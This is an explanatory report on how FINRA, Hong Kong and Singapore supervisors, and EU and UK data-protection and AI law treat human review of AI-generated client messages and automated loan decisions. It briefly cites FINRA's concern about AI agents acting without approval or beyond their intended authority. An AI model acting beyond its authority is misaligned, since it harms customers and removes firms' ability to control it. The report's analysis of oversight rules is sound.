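FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI, mostly lists practices that firms "may want to consider". These include testing a system for accuracy, reliability, integrity and privacy, then monitoring its prompts and outputs. Monitoring may involve storing logs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. FINRA doesn't say how many outputs people should check.

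| Subject | What FINRA's rules require | What the 2026 report suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Keep copies for the required period | Store logs of prompts and outputs |
| People | Record who approved, prepared or reviewed a message, depending on its class | Have people validate outputs and check regularly for errors or bias |
| The AI system | Have a reasonably designed system for overseeing the business that uses it | Test it, monitor it and track its versions |
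| AI agents | Follow the same rules as for any other technology | Track agents' actions, limit what they can do and decide where a person must step in |

The two columns partly overlap. A customer's question and the chatbot's answer are both correspondence, so the broker has to keep them even though FINRA only suggests logging prompts and outputs. The suggestion also covers everything the customer never sees, such as the firm's instructions to the model.

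A firm doesn't break a rule just by ignoring one of FINRA's suggested practices. But it still needs a system "reasonably designed" to comply with the rules, and a firm that keeps no logs and doesn't know which model it was running would find it hard to show that it has one. The suggestions probably influence what examiners expect to see.

FINRA's concerns about AI agents include systems that act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace afterwards. In the blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, lists the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, from conversational agents that carry out tasks for users to agents that execute trades. The post states that it creates no new requirements.

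Reviewing messages only after they are sent is harder to justify when an AI agent can also make trades. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that there is no charge for selling a fund, she may wait a week before selling, and a reviewer may find the mistake in time. If an agent gives her the same answer and then sells the fund at her request, the answer may still be correspondence that the broker can sample later, but that review will come too late to prevent the sale.

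In the generative AI section of its 2026 report, FINRA attributes its observations to a survey of firms and discussions with other regulators. The observations are fairly mild. Firms had started using generative AI mainly for efficiency in internal work, most commonly to summarise documents and extract information from them. PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* made the report sound more alarming by stating that examination findings showed firms' use of generative AI outpacing their controls. The section contains no such finding. PYMNTS may have relied on FINRA's statement that the report as a whole draws on its regulatory operations programmes, but that doesn't mean the suggestions about AI describe problems that examiners found at firms.

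### The proposal to drop compulsory prior approval

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, published on 9 July 2026, FINRA asked for comments on a plan to end the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures stating which categories need prior approval. If a firm did not require prior approval for some categories, it would have to train staff, document the training, check that staff followed the procedures and keep evidence of these steps. A firm could also continue to approve all retail communications before use.

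FINRA took most of this from its existing standard for institutional communications, which already lets firms review messages after sending them. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because a large pension plan can usually check a broker's claims for itself and many retail customers can't. FINRA has partly allowed for the difference by adding eight factors that firms should consider for retail messages:

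- how complex the product is, and how well the firm or its staff know it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services
- whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company
- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person
- whether it includes performance figures, rankings or comparisons
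- the medium and the method of distribution
- any history of problems with similar communications

The list doesn't include the number of recipients, which now separates retail communications from correspondence, although the method of distribution may partly cover it. It also doesn't include how often the AI system that wrote the message makes mistakes. FINRA describes the list as non-exhaustive, so a firm could add both factors, and a firm that had measured its system's error rate would have good reason to do so.

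The AI-written email recommending a bond fund would score high on several of the factors, so a sensible firm would probably keep approving it in advance. Non-promotional market commentary is already exempt. The change would matter most for messages in between, such as the dozens of short posts a broker might generate each week to advertise a savings feature in its app.

A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use and approve any message before the firm filed it with FINRA. Content standards would stay the same, except for simpler rules on recommendations, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them.

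The proposal would also change the rule for advertisements that compare or rank funds using categories the fund company created. Firms must currently file these with FINRA at least ten business days before use and wait for any corrections. Under the proposal, they could publish first and file within ten business days. FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days in 2025 to review messages filed after use, so a misleading ranking could circulate for about five weeks before the firm heard of the problem. FINRA acknowledges that more investors could act on false information in the meantime but considers the risk low, because only 13% of such filings between 2023 and 2025 fell short of its standards.

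### Why FINRA wants the change

Social media is part of the reason. The rule requires prior approval for static posts but not for interactive ones, and FINRA says the distinction has become difficult to apply.

AI adds a similar classification problem. To decide whether an AI-generated message needs approval, a firm must know how widely it will be sent and whether it recommends or promotes anything. This is easy to check for one brochure, but a firm using AI may have to check it for thousands of messages, and FINRA notes that AI's potential speed and volume compound the difficulty. FINRA also reports that some in the industry consider mandatory approval by a principal incompatible with using AI extensively to review and approve messages. It accepts that AI tools can form part of a firm's review, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

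The argument from volume seems right for chatbots and personalised messages, but the figures in the notice don't demonstrate it. FINRA's staff reviewed 177,399 retail communications that firms had to file between 2023 and 2025. They came from 593 firms, with an average of 299 each and a median of eight. Many retail communications never need filing, so the total volume is higher, but the notice doesn't include an estimate of that total or of how much of it AI produces.

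The same data offer a rare look at how well prior approval works. Under Rule 2210, a qualified principal should have approved each of these messages before the firm filed it. FINRA's staff still found that 10% of the 172,898 messages filed after first use didn't fully comply. The share was 24% among the 4,501 messages filed before use. New firms accounted for most of those failures, and 69% of their first-year filings didn't fully comply.

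These rates show that many faulty messages get through approval by a licensed person, but they aren't error rates for AI. The notice doesn't identify who or what wrote the messages, "noncompliant" includes technical violations, and firms have to file only certain kinds of message. The data also don't show how many mistakes principals corrected before filing, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors principals catch. Supporters of the proposal can argue that the present safeguard is weaker than it looks, while critics can reply that if a tenth of messages are faulty after approval, the share could well be higher without it.

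FINRA expects no "material loss of investor protections", although it concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications. It argues that principals will have more time for risky messages once they stop approving harmless ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that firms will use the saved hours for review instead of saving the money, and that they can tell in advance which messages are risky. The notice contains no data comparing error rates in the messages firms would keep approving and those they would stop approving.

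### What commenters made of it

Some people who work in communications review welcomed the plan. Mannello, who oversees advertising review at a broker, argued that messages vary in risk and that firms should assign reviewers where they protect investors most. Collins also supported the plan, noting that brokers' representatives and outside parties can now create more content than compliance staff can handle, but asked FINRA for clearer guidance on how to conduct and document reviews done after a message is used.

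The weakest part of the proposal is its standard for later checks. A signature before use is easy to verify, but whether a programme of later checks is "reasonably designed" is open to argument. One firm might read 500 messages a month and another 50, and both could call that reasonable until an examiner disagreed. FINRA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples, including sample sizes it would consider too small to be useful.

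ICFDT (2026), a comment letter from a body that certifies derivatives professionals, supports the change but doubts that firms could apply the factor on the preparer's qualifications. A message may have no single author to assess when a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step all contribute to it. ICFDT wants FINRA to apply the factor to the person who carried out or oversaw the validation, and firms to record that person's name. ICFDT sells credentials and acknowledges that it would gain from a rule that gave them weight.

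The recommendation is still sound. Under the current rule, a firm that distributes a retail message without a principal's approval must record who prepared or distributed it. If prior approval became optional, many more messages would depend on that record, and for AI-written ones it could name an employee who only pressed a button. ICFDT says naming the validator would impose no new obligation. That is doubtful, because Rule 2210 doesn't currently require that name. But naming the validator would give FINRA someone to question when an unapproved message turned out to be wrong.

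When FINRA proposed the current Rule 3110, two commenters opposed letting firms use risk-based review for transactions and correspondence because they thought it would weaken oversight, according to FINRA's account at the time. FINRA kept the approach, which its earlier guidance had allowed for correspondence, and the rule took effect in December 2014. FINRA therefore has a long record to draw on, but the July 2026 notice doesn't report how often correspondence is misleading compared with messages that a principal has approved. That comparison would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether to extend the approach to retail communications.

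In a letter on an earlier FINRA consultation, NASAA (2025), an association of state and other North American securities regulators, warned that AI systems can produce false or misleading information and that firms may use them without fully understanding, vetting and testing them. The letter came a year before the July 2026 notice and doesn't address it, but the concern is stronger if nobody has to read an AI-written advertisement before it appears.

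### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. The plan can take effect only if FINRA files a rule change with the SEC and the SEC approves it. Until then, principals must still approve retail communications before use.

In October, Almazora (2026) reported in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the SEC had approved a different change to Rule 2210, which lets brokers show customers targeted returns. The SEC had given notice of that filing in February, so approval took roughly eight months. If the plan on prior approval moved at a similar pace, it would be unlikely to take effect before the second half of 2027. Brokers don't need that change for a chatbot's one-to-one answers, which they can already review as correspondence.

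## Hong Kong and Singapore rules on checking output before the client sees it

In Hong Kong, a person must check a chatbot's fund recommendation before the customer sees it, even if it goes to only one customer, because the securities supervisor classifies AI output by subject rather than by number of recipients. A US broker's chatbot can send one customer the same recommendation without anyone at the firm reading it first. Hong Kong's banking supervisor asks banks to keep chatbots under human control while they are new. Singapore lets each firm decide how much checking each use of AI needs, under guidelines finalized in October 2026.

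### The uses Hong Kong calls high-risk

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses Hong Kong's brokers, fund managers and investment advisers. On 12 November 2024 it issued a circular on generative AI language models, effective immediately. According to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), the SFC had seen firms using these models to answer clients through chatbots, summarise information and write research reports. MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* also lists identifying investment signals and writing computer code.

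According to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, the circular also covers third-party products that a licensed firm uses in its regulated business. It therefore still applies when a broker rents its chatbot from a technology company for that business.

Under most of the circular, firms decide how to match their controls to the risk. Two of its four core principles matter most for review. According to Freshfields' summary, senior managers must stay closely involved throughout a system's life, and a firm that develops or customises a model must validate its results before deployment. The other two deal with cybersecurity and data, and with outside suppliers.

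The SFC is much more specific about investment recommendations, advice and research for clients. It generally treats these uses as high-risk because a faulty output could lead a firm to recommend an unsuitable product. Ocorian's *Generative AI* (2025) also identifies advice and research as the uses that need extra measures.

### What the person has to check

For a high-risk use, the firm must have a person review the output for factual accuracy before passing it to the user. The SFC's main concern here is hallucination, when a model produces a plausible but false statement.

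Suppose a broker's chatbot drafts a recommendation of a bond fund that gives the annual charge as 0.8% instead of 1.5%. A reviewer has to check the draft against the fund's documents and correct it before the client reads it. Finding the mistake in a sample a week later doesn't meet the requirement, even if the broker then apologises and pays compensation.

A recommendation can also be factually accurate but unsuitable for the client, such as a long-dated bond fund for someone who needs the money next spring. The SFC's general conduct rules already require recommendations to be suitable, so someone has to check the draft against the client's circumstances as well as the fund's fact sheet. The reviewer is the obvious person to do this.

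The requirement is easier to meet in decision support. If the AI drafts a recommendation for a licensed adviser, the adviser can check it before speaking to the client, so the firm needs no extra reviewer. But forwarding the draft unchecked doesn't meet the requirement. The requirement is also easier to meet for research, because the firm can review each report once for all its clients.

The firm must also validate the model, monitor it after launch and test whether its answers stay consistent when users word their questions differently. A client who asks "Is this fund safe?" should get the same account of the risks as one who asks "How could I lose money on this?" If the two answers conflict, a reviewer who reads one answer at a time could easily approve both without noticing.

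Finally, the firm has to tell users that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate. A warning offers little protection by itself, since the client can't tell which figure to doubt. The SFC requires this warning in addition to the human check, so a firm can't replace its reviewers with a disclaimer.

Sampling is still useful under these rules because reviewers miss some errors. A broker could have a second person recheck a sample of approved recommendations to see how well the first reviewers are doing.

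### Hong Kong's banks and the "early stage"

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, addressed customer-facing AI three months before the SFC did. When it issued *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), banks were using generative AI mostly for internal chatbots and coding. The HKMA expected its use to spread to customer chatbots, targeted marketing and automated investment advice.

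The HKMA gave two reasons for extra safeguards: generative models are hard to explain, and they hallucinate. Its definition of hallucination includes answers that leave out important information, so a loan summary that omits the early repayment charge would count.

The HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop "during the early stage" of deploying a customer-facing application. It describes this as a person keeping control in the decision-making process to ensure that the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading.

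The HKMA's wording is less exact than the SFC's. It doesn't say that a person must read each answer before the customer does, and it places the expectation under model validation, which could suggest that it has closely supervised trials in mind. But a person can hardly ensure that a live answer is accurate without seeing it first, so prior approval is the safest reading. A bank might also argue for review by exception, if staff decide which subjects the chatbot may handle and take over the rest. Sampling messages after they are sent is the hardest approach to defend, because staff can no longer control what the customer was told.

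The HKMA doesn't define how long the early stage lasts either. The phrase refers to deploying applications, so a bank that launches its first chatbot in 2027 is probably in the early stage even if its competitors have run theirs for years. A sensible bank would decide before launch what evidence would justify reviewing fewer answers. For example, if reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the bank could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%, provided that the reviewers missed nothing and the system hadn't changed.

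In the early stage of using generative AI, banks should let customers opt out of it and ask for a person to intervene, as far as practicable. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to request a review of the AI's decision. Banks must also disclose that they use AI, what they use it for, and what its limitations are. These rights are most useful to customers who already suspect a problem.

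### What the HKMA has done since

The HKMA also runs a sandbox in which banks try out generative AI with the supervisor's involvement. *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024) promised participants early supervisory feedback and listed risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience as the expected uses.

The first group of banks began trials in early 2025 and finished that October. In *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025), the HKMA celebrated their "graduation" and welcomed a second group. In a circular the same day, HKMA (2025) encouraged all banks to use a report on the lessons learned, including how to evaluate a model's output and monitor it after launch. Better evaluation could eventually help a bank justify less review, but encouragement to use the report isn't permission to stop checking.

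In 2026 the HKMA's public statements turned to accountability and AI agents. Raymond Chan, its executive director for enforcement, told the Asian Financial Forum that AI now sometimes makes decisions instead of just assisting. He said the HKMA would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a problem in a bank's internal controls (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

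On 15 October the HKMA published a framework called "ART", for accountability, resilience and trust, as 第一财经 reported in *香港金管局公布“ART”框架 推动银行业负责任应用人工智能* (2026). That brief report doesn't mention the 2024 expectation of a human in the loop. A bank launching a chatbot should assume that this expectation still applies unless the bank can point to wording that replaces it.

At Hong Kong's FinTech Week in November, financial secretary Paul Chan said that AI agents can carry out tasks, but the institutions that deploy them must answer for the agents' actions. HKMA chief executive Eddie Yue announced an expert panel on agents and a discussion paper on how banks use them, now財經 reported in *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*. One response to the paper, Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, proposes a practical test of whether a customer can challenge an agent's decision and applies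 it to a hypothetical loan application. The test addresses a gap in the 2024 circular, because customers can do little with a right to request a review if they can't find out what to dispute.

Lai (2026) writes in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. A small bank may therefore find it cheaper to keep a person reading every chatbot answer, while a large one can pay specialists to measure the chatbot's error rate and make a case for sampling.

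### Singapore's approach

Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) predicted that the SFC's circular would influence other financial regulators. A year later, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) took a different approach, proposing guidelines with no list of uses that need prior approval.

MAS published its proposed guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover oversight of AI, systems for managing its risks, controls over its life cycle, and the staff and resources a firm needs, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). They complement MAS's older principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes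 consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

Under the proposal, a firm's controls should be "proportionate to the assessed materiality of AI-related risks", according to Fintech News Singapore. The firm keeps a list of its AI uses and rates each one on impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the harm a failure could do to customers or the firm. Complexity is how complicated or novel the technology is. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the AI, including how much autonomy it has and how far people are involved. The firm then chooses its controls, including human oversight, to match the rating.

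Reliance matters most for a firm that wants to review less. If a bank removes the reviewer who reads its chatbot's answers, it relies on the chatbot more, so the rating may rise and the bank may need stronger controls elsewhere. The bank therefore can't fairly justify removing the reviewer by citing a low rating it earned with the reviewer in place.

MAS finalised the guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks across the life cycle and from third-party AI, and application in proportion to risk. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) quotes an MAS statement that respondents to the consultation had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach.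 One respondent, the Asian securities industry body ASIFMA (2026), strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible adoption while protecting consumers and markets. Support from firms isn't surprising, because this approach leaves them more choice than a fixed rule on prior approval would.

The requirements on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert. The proposal placed human oversight among the life cycle controls, so firms probably have until October 2028 to meet the human oversight requirements. Singapore's existing rules on investment advice apply in the meantime. MAS guidelines aren't law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks.

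Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two practical guides published in March 2026: a MAS toolkit with case studies from financial firms, and a handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore on guardrails for generative AI.

Singapore's position on agents is less settled. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported in July that agents used in wealth management and client engagement could soon face more safety checks before carrying out a task. According to Tan, MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

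### One fund recommendation and one balance enquiry

Suppose a customer asks a firm's chatbot how much cash is in her account, then asks where to invest it. The chatbot tells her the balance and recommends a bond fund. The table shows how the three texts apply to each answer. The firm is a broker under the SFC's circular, a bank under the HKMA's, and either in Singapore.

| Text | Fund recommendation | Balance enquiry |
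|---|---|---|
| SFC circular | A person must check the facts first. Sampling can only be an extra control | Not among the high-risk uses, so sampling can be enough if the firm has tested the system |
| HKMA circular | A person keeps control in the early stage. Later the check depends on risk, and sampling alone would be hard to justify | The early-stage expectation applies here too. Later, sampling is probably enough |
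| MAS guidelines | The firm would probably rate the risk high and check first, though the approach doesn't fix this in advance | The firm would probably rate the risk low, and sampling could be enough |

The HKMA's treatment of the balance enquiry looks excessive because its circular makes no exception for simple questions. The HKMA does tell banks to take a risk-based approach, which gives them some room to argue for lighter checks. A bank can also avoid most of the problem by using the language model only to work out what the customer is asking for. Ordinary software then takes the figure from her account record and puts it into a fixed sentence. If the model writes the sentence instead, software can check every balance it quotes against the record, which is cheaper and more thorough than sampling.

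Compliance is harder when one conversation includes both balances and recommendations. A broker that wants to send balances immediately but hold recommendations for review needs a filter to tell them apart, and its compliance with the SFC's circular then depends on how accurately the filter does this.

Suppose a broker's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 2,000 contain a recommendation. A filter that catches 95% of those 2,000 holds 1,900 for review and lets 100 reach clients without review. Each of those 100 fails the SFC's requirement. If the filter also wrongly holds 1% of the other answers, reviewers get another 980 drafts. At five minutes each, reading all 2,880 takes 240 hours a month.

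To find what the filter is missing, the broker would do better to test it with invented conversations, including ones where the customer never uses the word "recommend", than to sample the released answers. Only about one in 970 released answers contains a recommendation, so a random sample of 500 has roughly a 40% chance of including even one.

### What prior checks cost in live chat

The obvious objection to prior approval is that it removes live chat's main benefit, speed. If a customer gives up waiting and telephones, the firm pays for both the chatbot and the call.

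This objection is strongest against the HKMA's expectation, because that expectation covers routine questions as well as advice. The HKMA's circular doesn't discuss waiting times, but it partly answers the objection by limiting the expectation to the early stage, which should make the delay temporary. This is less reassuring than it could be, because banks don't know when the early stage will end.

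The objection is much weaker for fund recommendations. A customer who will hold a fund for ten years loses little by waiting a day for a recommendation. If she invests HK$500,000 because the chatbot gave the annual charge as 0.8% when it was 1.5%, she pays about HK$35,000 more over the ten years than she expected, even if the fund doesn't grow.

A broker can also keep much of the chatbot's speed. The chatbot can answer factual questions about the fund at once, ask about the customer's aims and finances, and draft a recommendation while she is still online. An adviser then checks the draft and sends it, so the customer waits only for the recommendation, where a mistake would harm her most.

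## When occasional checks make a decision automated under European and UK law

If a bank's staff stop reading the loan applications that an AI system recommends refusing, the refusals can fall under special rules in European Union (EU) and UK data protection law. These rules cover decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. They give the refused customer extra rights, and in the EU the bank needs a legal exception to make such decisions.

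These rules apply to decisions about people, so they rarely affect a chatbot's answers. Telling a customer that she can repay her loan early without a charge is giving information, even if it's wrong, but assessing her income and spending and then telling her that she doesn't qualify for a loan is probably making a decision.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the GDPR's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Whether Article 22 covers a refused loan therefore depends on whether the decision was *solely* automated.

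Read literally, the word would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Rijo adds that the authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a bank can't wait for customers to object before it complies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since agreed, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

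### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

The CJEU took that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

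If that argument had succeeded, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender, which made the decision, couldn't explain it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points to the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". On that analysis, producing the score was an automated decision even though people at the bank took part in the process, because they nearly always followed the score.

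The ruling concerned an outside agency, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when bank employees follow the bank's own AI. Its reasoning still applies fairly well, because it depends on what determined the outcome rather than who signed the letter.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose staff read 100 recommended refusals and accept 98. The AI may have been right 98 times, or staff may have stopped assessing its recommendations. Experiments on people who check AI output make the second explanation hard to dismiss. A bank could help distinguish the two by planting a few wrong recommendations to see whether staff reject them, as it can with a chatbot's answers.

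### One file in 50

Suppose a bank's AI recommends refusing 5,000 loan applications a month. Staff read 100 of them before the bank replies, and the bank refuses the other 4,900 on the AI's recommendation alone.

Article 22 protects each person who is subject to a decision, and an applicant whose file nobody opened does not benefit from a review of someone else's. The 4,900 unread refusals are therefore solely automated on any natural reading, however well the sample tests the model. The bank could argue that people control the process as a whole, because they chose the model, set its cut-off score and would switch it off if the sample looked bad, but none of this means that a person considered those 4,900 applications.

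When staff read 100 of 5,000 files, those 100 decisions fall outside Article 22 only if the readers can change the result, seriously consider doing so, and read the files in time. If they read the sample a week after the refusal letters have gone out, just as reviewers usually check chatbot messages after they are sent, all 5,000 decisions are automated. Under review by exception, if a filter sends 800 borderline applications to an underwriter who decides them properly, only those 800 decisions have human involvement.

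A fine from outside finance suggests how expensive a mistake could be. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and for not telling drivers enough about it. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). That timing matters for a bank that checks a sample only after decisions are made. Enforcement was slow, as the French authority had received the drivers' complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

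### When an EU bank may refuse loans automatically

Article 22 has three exceptions. A bank may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Consent must be freely given, so a bank relying on it should offer a human decision to anyone who refuses.

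The contract exception is the obvious one for lending, but a bank whose staff read every file until last year may find it hard to show that automation is "necessary". EU governments want to make this easier. A compromise text from April 2026, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but adds an explanation that automation can be necessary even when a person could have made the decision. That would remove the simplest objection to the bank's argument, but it would leave open whether saving staff time is a good enough reason.

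The change isn't law yet. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states had agreed their position on the wider package, but that final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

### What a refused customer can ask for

A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the customer obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it uses automated decisions and give her meaningful information about their logic. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers them a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Rijo describes how an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit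 agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

Honouring these rights takes much less staff time than reading every file. At 20 minutes each, reading all 5,000 files would take nearly 1,700 hours a month. If a tenth of the 4,900 customers ask for a human review, those reviews and the sample together would take about 200 hours.

Most of that saving comes from customers who don't ask for a second look. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 5% of the 4,900, or 245 people. If they are no more likely to complain than anyone else, about 25 get a second look and 220 don't. Someone refused a loan knows it, unlike a borrower who hasn't noticed a missing charge, but she may assume the bank had a good reason. A clear explanation of the refusal is therefore important, because it lets her see, for example, that the bank has counted a debt she paid off in March.

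EU consumer credit law goes further for the loans it covers. A 2023 directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of their data. The customer whose file was among the 100 would also have that right.

### The same files under UK law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old Article 22 still applies to a refusal made on 4 February.

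The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection authority, applied this definition to sampling in draft guidance of March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. A UK bank that reads one file in 50 would therefore find it very hard to argue that the other 49 decisions weren't solely automated.

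Under the draft, anyone who does read a file should understand how the system works and where it fails, consider the relevant data, and be able to change the result before the bank applies it. The bank should keep a record of what that person did. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does a promise to review the decision if the customer complains. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only after a challenge. The ICO concludes that this lacks meaningful human involvement.

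A computer can apply a rule without making a decision in this sense. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and has a system apply the rule. By the same logic, software that turns away loan applicants under 18 is probably only carrying out a decision that people at the bank already made. A model does make a decision when it weighs an applicant's spending against her repayment history.

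So the 4,900 unread refusals are automated in both places, but the consequences differ.

| | EU (Article 22) | UK (Articles 22A to 22D) |
|---|---|---|
| May the bank refuse loans this way? | Only under the contract, law or explicit consent exception | Generally yes, if it provides the safeguards |
| What can the customer ask for? | A person's intervention, a chance to give her view, a way to contest the decision, and an explanation of the logic | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, a person's intervention and a way to contest the decision |
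| What if the AI uses health data or other sensitive data? | Explicit consent, or a law based on substantial public interest | The general permission no longer applies, and the bank needs explicit consent or a public interest condition |

The ICO describes the UK change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. This helps a bank that wants to read fewer files, because it doesn't have to show that automation is necessary, only that customers can find out about the decision and have it reconsidered.

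Lenders may overlook the limit on sensitive data. An ordinary credit score may use none, but the current-account transactions fed to a model may include payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. If the model's decision is based even partly on such data, the stricter conditions apply. A bank can reduce the risk by removing those payments from the model's input, but it would then need to check that the filter works.

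The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells expected a final version that summer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The wording on spot checks could change, but it follows so closely from the Act's definition that a reversal seems unlikely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is a reason to keep the guidance specific.

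### What the AI Act adds for lenders and insurers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud. The list also includes assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't include investment advice, car insurance or loans to companies.

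Under the AI Act, a system's risk category depends on its purpose, not on how many files people read. If an underwriter properly decides every application, a bank's lending decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but its credit-scoring model is still high-risk under the AI Act.

Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. A bank using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

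The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to read every output. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two people must do so separately. Its drafters evidently chose not to require case-by-case checks for credit. A lender might therefore satisfy Article 14 with a well-designed sample and good monitoring, while 49 of every 50 refusals remained solely automated under the GDPR. It has to comply with both laws, so satisfying Article 14 doesn't exempt it from the GDPR's stricter test.

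For now, only the GDPR's test in Article 22 applies. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment, including those in Article 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, which gives lenders another 16 months to prepare. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

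### Chatbots have to disclose that they are AI

Most client messages fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering questions, explaining charges or describing funds. They are subject to a lighter duty under Article 50, which requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* notes that the Omnibus amendment did not change this duty, and the law firm COBALT confirms that it has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate duty, which requires AI providers to mark generated content so that software can detect it, was postponed to 2 December 2026, according to the law firm VdA.

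An EU bank can meet the disclosure duty with one sentence at the top of the chat window, without reading any answers.

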